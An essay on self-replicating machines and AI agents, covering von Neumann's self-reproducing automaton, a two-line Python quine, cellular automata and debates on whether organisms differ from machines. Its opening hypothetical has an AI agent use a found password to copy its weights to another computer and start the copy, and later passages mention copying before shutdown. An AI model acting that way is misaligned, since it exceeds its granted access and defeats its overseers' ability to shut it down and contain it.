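# Self-Replicating AI That Builds New Machines, and the Line Between Organisms and Machines

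## The question and the terms it needs

A self-replicating machine is an artificial system that produces a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s, mostly as abstract automata, automatic factories and space probes. Artificial intelligence has added another candidate, software that can operate other computers and can therefore move, copy and start programs, including its own. Related systems help design robots, shape clusters of living cells and train new AI models. Biologists and philosophers long treated reproduction as one of the features that separate organisms from machines, so these systems raise the questions of what they can do and whether a machine that reproduces still counts as a machine.

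Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a rented computer. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal; here the word usually means a language model connected to software tools. The model's *weights* are a file of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The *harness* is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, keeps a memory of its work and turns its output into actions, such as running a command or opening a file. During a job, the agent finds a password for a second computer. It copies the weights and harness there, installs the supporting software, starts the program and sends it a test question. The program answers. Two agents are now running, and the new one can look for a third computer.

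If someone at the company ordered the copy, this is ordinary tool use, much like making a backup. If the company ordered something else, and a clumsy instruction or a flaw in training led the agent to copy itself, an engineer would call it a malfunction and look for the fault. A biologist could disregard the orders and say this looks like reproduction, because one agent has become two and each can make more.

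These descriptions are compatible. "Tool" and "malfunction" describe the event in relation to what a maker or user wanted, while "reproduction" describes how the world changed. Cattle, for example, reproduce even though a farmer uses them for his own ends. But the choice of description affects what people do next. Switching off a faulty machine ends the fault, whereas stopping something that reproduces requires finding every copy, because a single survivor can start the process again.

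### Altering, copying, constructing

Three abilities are easy to confuse. *Altering another agent* means changing the behaviour of an existing agent, which leaves the number of agents the same. One agent might rewrite the standing instructions that another reads when it starts, or train another model further and so change its weights. *Copying itself*, as the agent on the rented computer did, adds another agent of the same kind. *Constructing a new machine* means making something that did not exist before in that form. The new machine can be a body, such as a robot that another robot assembles from modules, or a cluster of living cells that another cluster forms by sweeping loose cells together. It can also be a brain, meaning a new model that an agent trains, or a controller, the program that moves a robot's limbs.

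A system can have any one of these abilities without the others. An agent that can copy files may be unable to train a model, and a car plant constructs thousands of cars but does not construct other car plants. To reproduce as an animal does, a machine would have to combine construction with copying by building a body and putting into it a brain that could do the same.

### The line that reproduction used to draw

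People compared bodies with machines long before there were computers. *Machines of life* (Chowdhury, 2018), a review of the molecular machinery inside cells, traces the comparison from Aristotle to the present. Descartes held that animals were living machines. Leibniz partly agreed, but thought that living bodies, unlike man-made machines, were machines even in their smallest parts. In an anecdote that has several versions, Queen Christina of Sweden answered Descartes by pointing to a clock and telling him to make it produce offspring.

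Immanuel Kant argued for the same idea in section 65 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He observed that an organism's parts produce one another, and that organisms produce other organisms, replace lost parts and repair themselves. A watch does none of this, though one of its wheels can move another.

The conclusion he drew was more guarded than the example suggests. Kant, in *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later division of the same book, calls the search for mechanical explanations of living things rational and even meritorious. He denies only that human beings can get by on mechanism alone: our understanding is such that we cannot conceive how an organized being is possible without thinking of it in terms of ends. He also endorses a distinction that he takes from the naturalist Blumenbach, between the merely mechanical formative power in all matter and a "formative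 drive" in organized bodies. A watch that did make watches would therefore not refute Kant by itself. He could still ask where its organization came from, and if the answer was "from a watchmaker", the purpose would lie outside the watch. (Modern philosophers have turned this reply into explicit criteria for telling a system's own goals from those of its maker.)

By the end of the nineteenth century, biologists could use measurements to argue about whether the body was a machine. In *The Story of the Living Machine* (1899), the American biologist H. W. Conn defined a machine as an apparatus designed to change one kind of energy into another for a definite purpose, and asked whether the human body met the definition. Scientists had spent up to twelve days in a small sealed chamber while colleagues compared the energy in their food with the energy in the heat, work and waste they produced.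 The totals matched as far as the apparatus could measure, which indicated that the body neither created nor destroyed energy. Conn concluded that the body, apart from its mental side, was a machine in the same sense as a steam engine, and rather more efficient.

That does not sharply separate a man from a locomotive, but Conn found other differences. Green plants add to the world's stock of complex chemical compounds, while artificial machines only deplete it. More important for this subject, living machines reproduce, and he called this "the one essential point of difference" that had allowed natural processes to construct them. He reasoned that reproduction preserves a type from one generation to the next, variation modifies it, and heredity passes characters on to the descendants. Given enough time, these together can produce very complicated machines that no engineer planned. Reproduction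 therefore mattered to Conn because of what it makes possible over many generations, and a single act of copying would have mattered little to him.

In *The Dynamics of Living Matter*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb (1906) described organisms as chemical machines and gave a fuller list of the powers that man-made machines lack: "automatic development, self-preservation, and reproduction". He called this difference fundamental only "for the present", and said that nothing ruled out producing living matter artificially one day.

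The word "automatic" is important here. Loeb counted the instinct by which a fly lays her eggs on meat, where the larvae can feed, among the mechanisms of self-preservation. He traced a number of such instincts to the way an animal's body turns in response to light, gravity or diffusing chemicals, without needing to suppose that the animal was aware of what the behaviour was for. Similarly, a software agent that copied itself shortly before a shutdown would have done something self-preserving, whether or not it wished to survive.

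The English writer Samuel Butler had attacked the line between organisms and machines before Conn or Loeb drew it. His letter of 13 June 1863 to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, *Darwin among the Machines*, began with his generation's pride in its mechanical improvements and turned to considerations that might humble it. Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, Butler addressed reproduction directly. The novel presents the argument that machines already make machines, and that this still counts as reproduction even though people make them do it. Red clover cannot set seed without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The argument treats the bee as part of that system, and humans as playing the same role for machines.

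Another objection was that machines make machines of other kinds, not their own. Butler replied that very few creatures directly produce their own kind either. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and only then a butterfly. He granted that the machines of his day had no more than "the germ of a true reproductive system". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicating machines, places Marshall and George Eliot beside him as the writers who led such speculation in the late nineteenth century.

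The clover argument works against the view that a thing must reproduce without help in order to reproduce at all. Even Kant did not hold that view, since he described the two sexes of a species as forming "an organizing whole" that no single body contains. But the argument does not show that steam engines reproduced. The bee carries pollen from one clover plant to another, and the design for new clover is already in the clover, whereas people designed and built steam engines.

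The eggs of a Pacific sea urchin do not ordinarily develop until a sperm enters them, but Loeb started their development without sperm. He put the eggs in sea water with an added fatty acid for a minute, then in more concentrated sea water for about half an hour. This treatment only triggered development, and the design of the sea urchin was already in the egg. No comparable treatment would have made a steam engine produce another, because the engine's design was in the drawing office and in the workmen's heads.

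The agent on the rented computer does better than Butler's machines on this point, because it has access to a complete file of its own weights and does the copying itself.

### Copying a file and building from a description

An AI that copies itself does worse when judged by how much of the new agent it made. To copy a file, a computer reads each bit and writes the same bit somewhere else. The procedure is the same for a language model's weights as for a holiday photograph, whatever the bits mean.

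Building from a *description*, a stored plan that is the counterpart of a genome, requires machinery to read the plan, collect materials and make what it specifies. If the product is to reproduce too, it also needs its own copy of the plan. A living cell does all this when it grows and divides. It copies its genome as a string of chemical letters, and it also reads the genome to build the proteins that largely make up the cell.

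The agent copies its files and relies for the rest on its *host environment*, which means everything that a replicator uses but does not make. For an agent, this includes electricity, chips, an operating system and a network. For a robot that assembles robots, it includes any parts prepared and placed within reach. Every replicator needs a host environment. Even a rabbit does not make its oxygen or grass, but it does build all its own cells from what it takes in. The agent copies itself onto a computer that already exists, so a closer comparison is a virus, which relies on the machinery of the cell it infects. Assessing a claim that a machine has replicated itself therefore requires knowing what the machine was supplied with ready-made.

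The difference between copying and building also matters to Conn's reason for caring about reproduction. A file copy is normally exact. A thousand exact copies of one agent, all with the same instructions, have reproduction and heredity but no variation, so natural selection cannot act on them. Agents could introduce variation by altering one another's instructions or weights between rounds of copying, although this alteration would not itself be reproduction.

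### What an agent can do, and what each kind of evidence can show

A system's *capability* is what it can do when instructed, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do without instruction. If researchers tell an agent to copy itself and it succeeds, as some agents have in controlled tests, they have measured a capability. To measure a propensity, they would have to give the agent a different task, leave the means of copying within its reach, and record how often it copied itself anyway. They would need further argument to extend the result beyond that task and setting.

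Other kinds of evidence also have limits. A mathematical proof can show that a machine of a certain design would build a copy of itself from certain parts. This shows that the idea contains no contradiction, but nobody may know how to make the parts. Philosophical argument can show which systems a definition of "organism" includes, and can cast doubt on a definition that includes flames or crystals, but it cannot predict what any particular agent will do.

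Simulations let researchers follow replicating programs through thousands of generations and watch for evolution as it happens. But a programmer wrote the physics of the simulated world, and copying may be far easier there than anywhere else. Laboratory construction answers the objection that such replication is only software. When a robot or a cluster of cells assembles another, the replication is physical, although it takes place on a bench with materials the experimenters supplied.

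Controlled tests of AI agents come closest to the case of the rented computer. Testers can repeat them, change the instructions and count the successes. But the test network may have weaker defences than a real one, and a model that is good enough may still fail because of a poor harness. Records of incidents outside such tests describe events that nobody staged, but the logs may have gaps, the organisation reporting the incident may want to protect its reputation, and there is usually no way of knowing how many similar agents in similar positions did nothing of the kind.

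## How a machine can build a copy of itself: von Neumann's construction

The mathematical evidence is the oldest. In September 1948, John von Neumann gave a talk in Pasadena that outlined how a machine could build a working copy of itself. He started from the observation that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Yet a builder seemingly must be more complicated than what it builds. Von Neumann (1951) gave the reason in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the printed version of the talk. An automaton that can produce another must in some way contain a complete description of it, and the means to interpret and carry out that description. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the screws it cuts. If builders are always more complicated than what they build, every generation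 of machines will be simpler than the last.

A machine that copies itself faces a further difficulty if it carries a plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so a complete plan has to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The same problem appears in the machines von Neumann later laid out on a grid of squares. The obvious way to describe such a machine is to list the state of every square. For a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* squares, he found that the list and its punctuation take up at least 2*n* + 12 squares, so the list cannot fit inside the machine.

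Von Neumann took his solution from the logician Alan Turing, who had defined a computing machine as a device that reads and writes marks on a paper tape. Turing proved that one fixed "universal" machine can do the work of any other, even one twice its size, if its tape holds a description of the other machine. The universal machine can stay small because the extra complexity is on the tape. Von Neumann wanted the same result for machines that build other machines.

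### The construction step by step

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir with many simple parts floating in it, and estimated that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. In lectures to a few friends that June, he had described eight: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, an organ that welds, an organ that cuts, and a muscle that contracts when stimulated. A machine in the reservoir could identify a part by testing it, since a girder passes no signal and a muscle contracts.

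The self-reproducing machine, E, consists of four assemblies of such parts and a description. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, which adapts the design to AI agents, writes it as

E = (A + B + C + D) + G

These letters are easier to follow than von Neumann's, in which D stood for A + B + C, F for the extra machinery and I for the description. A is the *constructor*. Given a description of any machine made of the standard parts, it builds that machine. B is a copier that only duplicates descriptions. C is a controller that switches A and B on in the right order. D is the payload, which is any machinery E carries that plays no part in reproduction. G is a chain of parts that encodes a description of A + B + C + D.

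One cycle of reproduction then runs as follows.

1. C starts A. A reads G as a set of instructions and builds a second A + B + C + D from the parts in the reservoir. The new machine has an empty place where a description should go.
2. C starts B. B copies G piece by piece, without carrying out any of the instructions in it.
3. C inserts the copy into the empty place, separates the new machine from the old one and sets it loose.

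The result is (A + B + C + D) + G, which is E again. The order of the steps can vary, and in lectures at the University of Illinois a year later, von Neumann had the copier go first. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe a version that carries two sets of the instructions and point out that the second set is not logically necessary.

The regress stops because G describes only A + B + C + D, not itself. The offspring gets its G from the copier, B, which duplicates the chain piece by piece, whether or not it encodes anything meaningful. So the machine uses G twice, once as instructions that A interprets and once as an object that B copies.

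The order of design isn't circular either. An engineer can design A, B and C to work with any description before deciding what it will contain, then write G and attach it once the design is complete. The construction also avoids the problem of complexity. No assembly reproduces alone, but A can build something larger than itself because a larger product only needs a longer G, and B can copy a chain longer than itself because it works from the original.

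### A program that prints itself

The following two lines are a complete Python program that shows the double use. When a computer runs them, it prints the same two lines.

```
plan = 'print("plan =", repr(plan)); print("exec(plan)")'
exec(plan)
```

The first line stores text under the name `plan`. The text looks like instructions, but the computer does not run it because it is in quotation marks, and it has printed nothing yet.

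The second line makes Python run the stored text, which contains two instructions. The first prints `plan =` and then `repr(plan)`, which is the stored text with its quotation marks put back. This reproduces line one. The second instruction prints `exec(plan)`, which is line two.

In von Neumann's terms, the stored text is G. The command `exec` interprets it, as A does, and `repr` copies it, as B does. The text refers to itself only by the short word `plan`, and `repr` supplies the quotation. If the text had to contain its own quotation, that quotation would need another inside it, and the program's text would never end.

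The program is much less impressive than E in one respect, because E's description covers its own constructor and copier. The program relies on Python's existing machinery to interpret and copy, and neither describes nor builds that machinery.

### Why the description must keep still, and how it can change

To copy G, B has to inspect each piece of it, which in von Neumann's grid means sending the piece a signal and reading the response. In a working machine, a test signal might start one part, which would start others, and the first piece might have changed by the time B reached the last. The finished copy might then not match any state the original was ever in. Von Neumann therefore required a description that is "quasi-quiescent", or inert while the copier works on it.

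Shape is another reason to copy a description of a machine rather than the machine itself. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp explain in *Who Needs Genomes?* that a copier can inspect a chain from end to end without dismantling it, but cannot reach the inside of a solid body that way. They add that neither reason necessarily applies in a computer, where a program can read any location in memory without disturbing it, so software can reproduce by copying itself whole.

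The split between machine and description also settles which accidents pass to the next generation. If something damages D and leaves G alone, the offspring will have a sound D, because A builds from G. Now suppose instead that a piece changes in the part of G that describes D. Call the new description G′ and the payload it describes D′. A builds A + B + C + D′, B copies G′, and the offspring is

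E′ = (A + B + C + D′) + G′

Its constructor, copier and controller all work, so it reproduces and passes D′ on to its descendants. This is an inherited mutation that doesn't impair reproduction.

The two-line program behaves the same way. If `# red` is added at the end of the stored text, just inside the closing quotation mark, it becomes a payload that appears in every copy but does nothing, because Python ignores whatever follows a `#`. Changing `red` to `blue` makes the program print a copy containing `blue`, which then prints another. But deleting a letter from the first `print` stops the program with an error before it prints any copy.

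Von Neumann also expected changes to the parts of G that describe A, B or C to make the next generation sterile. McMullin and colleagues argue that such changes may usually cause sterility, but that some could produce a constructor that reads descriptions by a slightly different code and still works. They wrote a program that builds its offspring by decoding a description with a lookup table, which is itself part of the description, and ran it in Tierra, a computer world of replicating programs. Programs with altered tables appeared and produced offspring with the same tables. When the researchers put a remote descendant's description into the original ancestor, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant, which showed that the code had changed. The result is preliminary, and the code was so simple that the researchers did not expect the changes to matter much for evolution, but one working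 case is enough to refute the claim that such changes always cause sterility.

### The parallel with DNA

A cell reads and copies its genome, just as von Neumann's machine does with G, and it uses different machinery for each task. The protein-making machinery works from a transcript of one stretch of DNA, three chemical letters at a time, while the copying machinery duplicates all the DNA, including long stretches that code for no protein. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared his description to a gene and his copier to the duplication of genetic material. McMullin and colleagues note that he made this comparison five years before Watson and Crick identified the double helix.

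In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner disagreed, and one part of his recorded interview for Web of Stories is titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right". He objected that the chromosome holds only the plan, and that something else has to do the building.

Von Neumann thought the parallel failed at one point, because a real gene probably contains general cues rather than a complete description of what it helps to produce. Cells also reproduce differently from E, which builds its offspring from loose parts beside it. A cell grows and splits, so each daughter starts with a share of the mother's working machinery.

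### Machines on a grid

The reservoir was hard to treat exactly, and it left out force and energy. Von Neumann's friend Stanisław Ulam suggested using a *cellular automaton* instead. This is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states, which all change together, step by step, under a single rule. In the version von Neumann adopted, a cell has 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Sixteen make the cell a piece of wire, which can be one of two kinds, point in one of four directions, and be idle or carry a pulse. Four let the cell combine signals, and the remaining eight are stages a blank cell passes through as it turns into something else.

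A machine in this world builds by sending pulses along an arm to a blank cell. One pulse followed by four time steps without one turns the cell into a wire pointing east. Four pulses in a row turn it into a junction. A pulse from the other kind of wire makes a wire cell blank again. The constructor can therefore read G and build any inert pattern one cell at a time, then start it with a final pulse.

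Von Neumann died before he finished the design, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it and published it in 1966. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using 32 states per cell instead of von Neumann's 29. The machine's body has 6,329 cells, its description takes up another 145,315, and it needs about 63 billion steps to make one copy. At a thousand steps a second, that takes two years, and its designers had not seen it finish. In 2008 William Buckley published self-replicating machines that use only the original 29 states, and by then a faster simulation method had cut the copying time to minutes.

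Edgar Codd showed in 1968 that eight states are enough, though his simpler rule required a larger machine. Tim Hutton's working version of 2009, which corrected some small errors in Codd's design, has more than 283 million cells. In 1984 Christopher Langton made a self-copying machine with only 86 cells, also using eight states, by giving up the constructor that can build anything.

Langton's replicator is a small loop of wire with an arm. Signals run round the loop, and each splits into two copies where the arm branches off. One copy stays in the loop, while the other travels to the tip of the arm and makes it grow forward or turn a corner. Eventually the arm closes on itself, the signals already inside it begin to circulate, and a second loop breaks away. As in von Neumann's construction, the signals are both followed as instructions and copied into the offspring, but the loop can build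 only another loop.

### Crystals, files and the growth of complexity

If 86 cells can reproduce, why did von Neumann want a machine of hundreds of thousands? A crystal grows without a constructor by adding layers of its own pattern, and if it breaks, each piece keeps growing. Von Neumann raised this case in the Illinois lectures. He said that crystals reproduce by any naive definition, yet nobody is willing to give them credit for it. He suggested also requiring that a self-reproducing thing be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit.

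That requirement should be somewhat stricter, since a crystal might pass on a few kinds of flaw. McMullin and colleagues use a distinction from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry between limited heredity, with a small number of heritable variants, and unlimited heredity, with an indefinitely large number. Langton's loop, like such a crystal, has limited heredity or something close to it, because few altered loops can reproduce at all. E has unlimited heredity because G can describe an endless variety of payloads.

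A copied computer file is a harder case. If one bit changes, every later copy has the change, and the number of possible files is practically endless, so copying a file is not trivial by the test of heredity. It seems trivial because the computer does all the copying and is not itself copied.

The AI agent that copied itself to a second rented computer falls between the two. Its weights and harness are the counterpart of G. They were inert files on a disk during the copying, and the second computer then ran them, so they were both copied and interpreted. The agent also did the controller's job, since it decided when to copy and started the copy running. But its host environment did the jobs of A and B.

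Barry McMullin reads von Neumann's work as an answer to the question of how machines could give rise to more complicated machines, with self-reproduction as a step on the way. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* take the same view, citing the Illinois lectures against the common impression that he only wanted to show that machines can reproduce. The design makes better sense on this reading. Because A can build whatever G describes, the same A, B and C can carry a trivial payload or a very elaborate one, and small changes in G can connect the two through a series of machines that all reproduce. A loop that can build only loops offers no such path to more complicated machines. H. W. Conn had valued reproduction for the same reason half a century earlier, and von Neumann supplied a mechanism that could do what Conn described.

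Von Neumann did not show that evolution would actually take that path. He thought there was a threshold of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build equal or better ones. He guessed that it lay in the millions of parts, but he had no precise measure of complexity to prove it with. On the grid, almost any random change destroys the machine, so the implementations have shown very little evolution.

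The payload is also useful without evolution. If G describes an extra machine F alongside A + B + C + D, then E builds an F each time it reproduces. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, calls this kind of machine a maker-replicator, meaning one that reproduces itself and also serves as a general-purpose factory. The chapter finds the first instance of the idea in von Neumann's theory.

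### What the construction takes for granted

The construction proves that self-reproduction involves no contradiction. When Queen Christina told Descartes to make a clock produce offspring, she was asking for something difficult but logically possible. The construction also refutes the argument that organisms are not machines because no machine could, even in principle, make another as complicated as itself.

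The proof assumes that the parts already exist, that plenty of them are within reach, and that energy and the laws of motion come from outside. Von Neumann told his audience in Illinois that by starting from ready-made parts he had thrown out half the problem, possibly the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how real matter could form them. He also saw that the result would be trivial if the elementary parts included whole organisms or things as capable as organisms.

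No organism is self-sufficient, as the clover and the rabbit show, and even humans must get nine of the amino acids in their proteins from food. This is the usual reply to critics who may say that a machine does not really reproduce itself if it needs a reservoir full of girders and muscles. Von Neumann made the related point that it is meaningless to ask how well a human would survive without saying where, because the answer is different on the surface of the earth and at the bottom of the sea.

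Self-replicators differ in how much they depend on outside supplies. A robot that snaps together two prepared halves of a robot depends on them far more than a bacterium living on sugar and salts does. Engineers use the word *closure* for the share of its parts, energy and information that a self-replicating machine can supply for itself, and that share can rise gradually. Freitas and Merkle report the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel's proposal for raising it. Engineers would begin with a replicator that assembles a few very complex parts. Once that works, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each, and try again, until the machine can assemble itself from the most primitive components or they meet an obstacle they cannot overcome.

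## Do organisms and machines differ in kind?

If a machine can in principle build another as complicated as itself, reproduction alone cannot distinguish organisms from machines. People who still think the two differ in kind mostly point to other properties. Some look at whose ends a system serves, or at whether it makes and repairs its own working parts. Others focus less on the individual and more on whether its population evolves. These properties occur together in a horse or a bacterium, so they are easy to treat as one. The agent that copied itself to a second rented computer has only some of them.

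### Whose ends a system serves

The philosopher Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, gives Kant's remarks about the watch a modern form. He accepts that organisms and machines both obey physical laws, turn energy into work and have parts that operate together towards some end. But he thinks a machine has *extrinsic purpose*, meaning that it works towards an end its maker or user gave it. An organism has *intrinsic purpose*, meaning that it acts on its own behalf, ultimately to maintain its own organization.

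He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which is good for the air conditioner, which in turn is good for its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. The chain of benefits ends with the elephant, so the heart has a function but the elephant does not.

Nicholson bases this argument on how the two kinds of system hold together. It would be weak if it depended only on whose benefit we chose to count. Someone makes the parts of a machine before the machine exists, then assembles them and replaces them when they wear out. The parts of an organism produce one another, as Kant observed, and the whole also affects what each part is like. For example, in the 1940s a biologist bred newt embryos with different numbers of chromosome sets, which changed the size of their cells. In embryos with one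 set, five to eight cells formed the wall of a kidney duct in cross-section. In embryos with five sets, one to three much larger cells stretched to form the wall, and the duct was the same size.

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that purpose is a matter of behaviour. If a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, they said, we must, to be consistent, credit both with the same kind of purpose. Nicholson offers as a counterexample the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and later excreted, and it influenced what physiologists thought about digestion. An inspection after Vaucanson's death showed that the excrement did not come from the grain, but had been loaded into the tail before each performance.

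A thermostat is a stronger case because it regulates temperature. But it remains a thermostat when someone switches it off, whereas an organism has to keep working to continue existing. The copied agent is like the thermostat in this respect, because the company could stop the program, leave its files on a disk for a year and start it again.

Frozen embryos are a problem for this part of the argument because they can survive for decades with their chemistry practically stopped. Nicholson could reply that an embryo had to build itself before it was frozen and must resume building itself after it thaws. That seems right, but then self-production, rather than the lack of an off switch, distinguishes the embryo from the thermostat.

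On Nicholson's account, an organism can also be a tool, as a farmer's cow is, without losing its own ends. An organism also need not have a natural origin. If biologists built a cell from scratch that then maintained and regenerated itself, Nicholson would count it as an organism.

The account is harder to apply to an agent that goes on copying itself after the company that ran it has closed. The agent no longer serves anybody, so it has lost its extrinsic purpose, unless the original maker's intention still counts. It has not gained an intrinsic purpose, because it does not produce its own parts.

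### Systems that make themselves

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a system that continuously produces its own components and its own boundary. They called this self-production *autopoiesis*. A cell, for example, makes the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that make more of them. The definition does not require reproduction, so a sterile animal still counts as living.

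A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter flows through it, but the biologist Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains why it is not an organism. He calls anything that channels a physical process, such as an enzyme or a membrane, a constraint. Unlike a flame, which does not make its wick, an organism uses energy to build constraints, each of which depends on others in the system and helps to produce others.

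Human red blood cells are a difficult case for the definition. When mature, they have no nucleus and cannot make new proteins, so they wear out after about four months. Read strictly, the definition implies that they are not alive, or are alive only as parts of a body.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar idea through Aristotle's theory of causes. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes a *material cause* as what undergoes a change and an *efficient cause* as what carries out the change, such as an enzyme. Rosen held that an organism takes in materials from outside but is *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that everything that carries out changes inside the organism is also produced inside it.

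To see why this is hard to achieve, suppose that a set of enzymes, *f*, turns food, A, into useful products, B. Enzymes decay, so something else, Φ, has to make new ones. Φ decays as well and needs a maker of its own, β, and so on. Adding makers will never end the series. Rosen ended it by bending it into a loop:

- *f* turns A into B
- Φ uses B to replace *f*
- β uses *f* to replace Φ
- B supplies β

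Only A comes from outside. Rosen's regress is like the one von Neumann faced with a plan that had to contain a plan of itself, but Rosen's is about maintaining a single system rather than building a second.

Jaeger relies on the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's account of what the loop might be in a real cell. Metabolism produces protein chains, fats and nucleic acids. The chains become working proteins only when they fold, which requires carefully regulated conditions inside the cell. Those conditions depend on pumps and channels in the membrane, which are also folded proteins. So each process depends on the results of the others.

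Unlike the closure that engineers measure, Rosen's is all or nothing, and it applies only to an organism's working parts, not its materials. The amino acids that people must get from food are materials, so needing them does not violate closure. But several vitamins become working parts of enzymes, and the human body cannot make them, so by a strict reading even humans are not quite closed.

Jaeger takes self-manufacture to be the basis of agency. An organism that must constantly remake itself has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep existing. To do that, it must deal with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food, which requires no thought or intention. An algorithm gets its task, data and computing environment from people, so he argues that its goals always come from outside, however indirectly. He concludes that the term "AI agent" is a misnomer, and that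 larger models will not change this because agency depends on organization, not size.

Engineers call a system an agent regardless of where its goals came from, so a system can be an agent in their sense but not in Jaeger's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the word "agent" means. But Jaeger also concludes that people should discuss the dangers of present-day narrow AI rather than the very unlikely prospect of true artificial agency. That conclusion doesn't follow for a system that can copy itself. Viruses don't manufacture themselves either, so they have no agency in Jaeger's sense, but they still cause epidemics.

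It is also unclear how permanent the difference is. Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-producing organization, as researchers have done with cellular automata and other formal systems. He adds that current AI models are not built this way, and cites mathematical arguments, some of them Rosen's, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. But a colony of robots that mined its own ore, made its own chips and repaired its own tools would not be simulating anything, and it is hard to see which link in Rosen's loop it would lack. Jaeger would still object that such robots run on software.

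### Software that outlives its hardware

Engineers design computers so that one machine can run many programs and one program can run on many machines. According to Jaeger, a cell does not separate program from machine in this way. The enzymes that read and copy the genome are its own products, but they work only after folding, and the genome does not specify how they fold. It is as if the tape of a Turing machine produced the head that reads it. He regards this as von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton made compatible with real physics.

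Some computer scientists use the term *mortal computation* for a system whose learning works only on the hardware that did the learning, and is lost with it. A dog's training is mortal in this sense, because nobody can read it out of one brain and load it into another. An AI agent's training is stored in weights that can be copied, so if one computer burns down, the agent can carry on from another that has the same weights.

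Mortal computation does not separate living things from machines, although the biologist Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, includes work on it in a list of arguments for separating them. Most machines are mortal too. A steam engine, for example, has no software that could move to another engine when the first rusts away. Some organisms also allow a degree of separation between software and hardware. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, describe flatworms whose cells hold a pattern of voltages that guides regrowth after an injury. When researchers rewrote the pattern, the worms permanently regenerated with two heads, although their genes were unchanged. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute replaced a bacterial cell's genome with a synthetic copy of a natural genome.

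Digital computers differ from nearly everything else, including horses and steam engines, because their software can outlive the hardware it runs on. This difference does not separate organisms from machines, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to get rid of a copied agent.

### Evolution as the test

All the criteria so far apply to a single individual, but NASA's working definition of life concerns what happens over generations. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". NASA adopted the definition from a suggestion by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its appeal is that evolution can account for complicated living things without a designer, which is the same appeal Conn saw in reproduction.

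Mules are the usual counterexample to definitions of life that require Darwinian evolution. A mule eats and heals, but it is almost always sterile, so it cannot take part in evolution. Neither can a lone rabbit until it finds a mate. In the definition of life he gave to Bender and colleagues, the biologist Eörs Szathmáry addresses this problem by distinguishing living systems, which have a metabolism, a boundary and a means of control, from units of evolution, which reproduce and vary. Most organisms are both, but a mule is only a living system. Szathmáry adds that a world could contain evolving units but no living systems. If he is right, a population of software agents could evolve without any of them being an organism.

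The word "chemical" rules this out by definition, and some researchers leave it out. The computer scientist Andy Adamatzky reduced the Darwinian idea to three words, "Reproduction. with mutations." Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works on AI at Google, wants evolutionary selection in the definition but says that the "matter" of life can be anything that supports computation, including a computer. Copies of an agent would meet these looser definitions if they had inherited differences that affected how fast they spread, but exact copies would not.

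### The case against a sharp line

Bongard and Levin, a roboticist and a biologist, think that people who deny that organisms are machines usually have an old-fashioned machine in mind, one that is predictable, separate from other machines, built from an engineer's drawing, and easy to take apart. They find modern machines that lack each of these features. Evolutionary algorithms have produced jet engines and robots by scoring random designs and altering the best ones, so no engineer drew the final design. An engineer can learn very little about what a large neural network will do by looking at a single connection. Factories make machines, and some desktop fabricators print most of their own parts.

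Bongard and Levin admit one difference that still mostly holds. In an animal, every level pursues its own goals. Cells keep their chemistry steady, tissues compete for resources, and a tadpole's face rearranges itself into a frog's even from an abnormal starting position. Engineers seldom build machines this way, so a robot's parts seldom work against the whole, as cancer cells do in an animal. Bongard and Levin expect this difference to disappear too.

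Their examples count against a list Nicholson published in 2019, which describes machines as efficient, clearly specified, and able to be stopped, taken apart and put back together. They count less against the earlier argument about purpose. An evolutionary algorithm may produce a jet engine that surprises its makers, but the engine still needs people to maintain it.

Bongard and Levin's new definition of a machine keeps part of that argument. They define a machine as a system that magnifies or automates an agent's ability to change the world. It may be designed or evolved, and its parts should be several steps removed from raw materials. The definition covers domesticated animals and algorithms that design better algorithms. As in Nicholson's account, a machine is useful to some agent, but here it can also be an organism. Nicholson already allowed that a cow has a function for the farmer,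 so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

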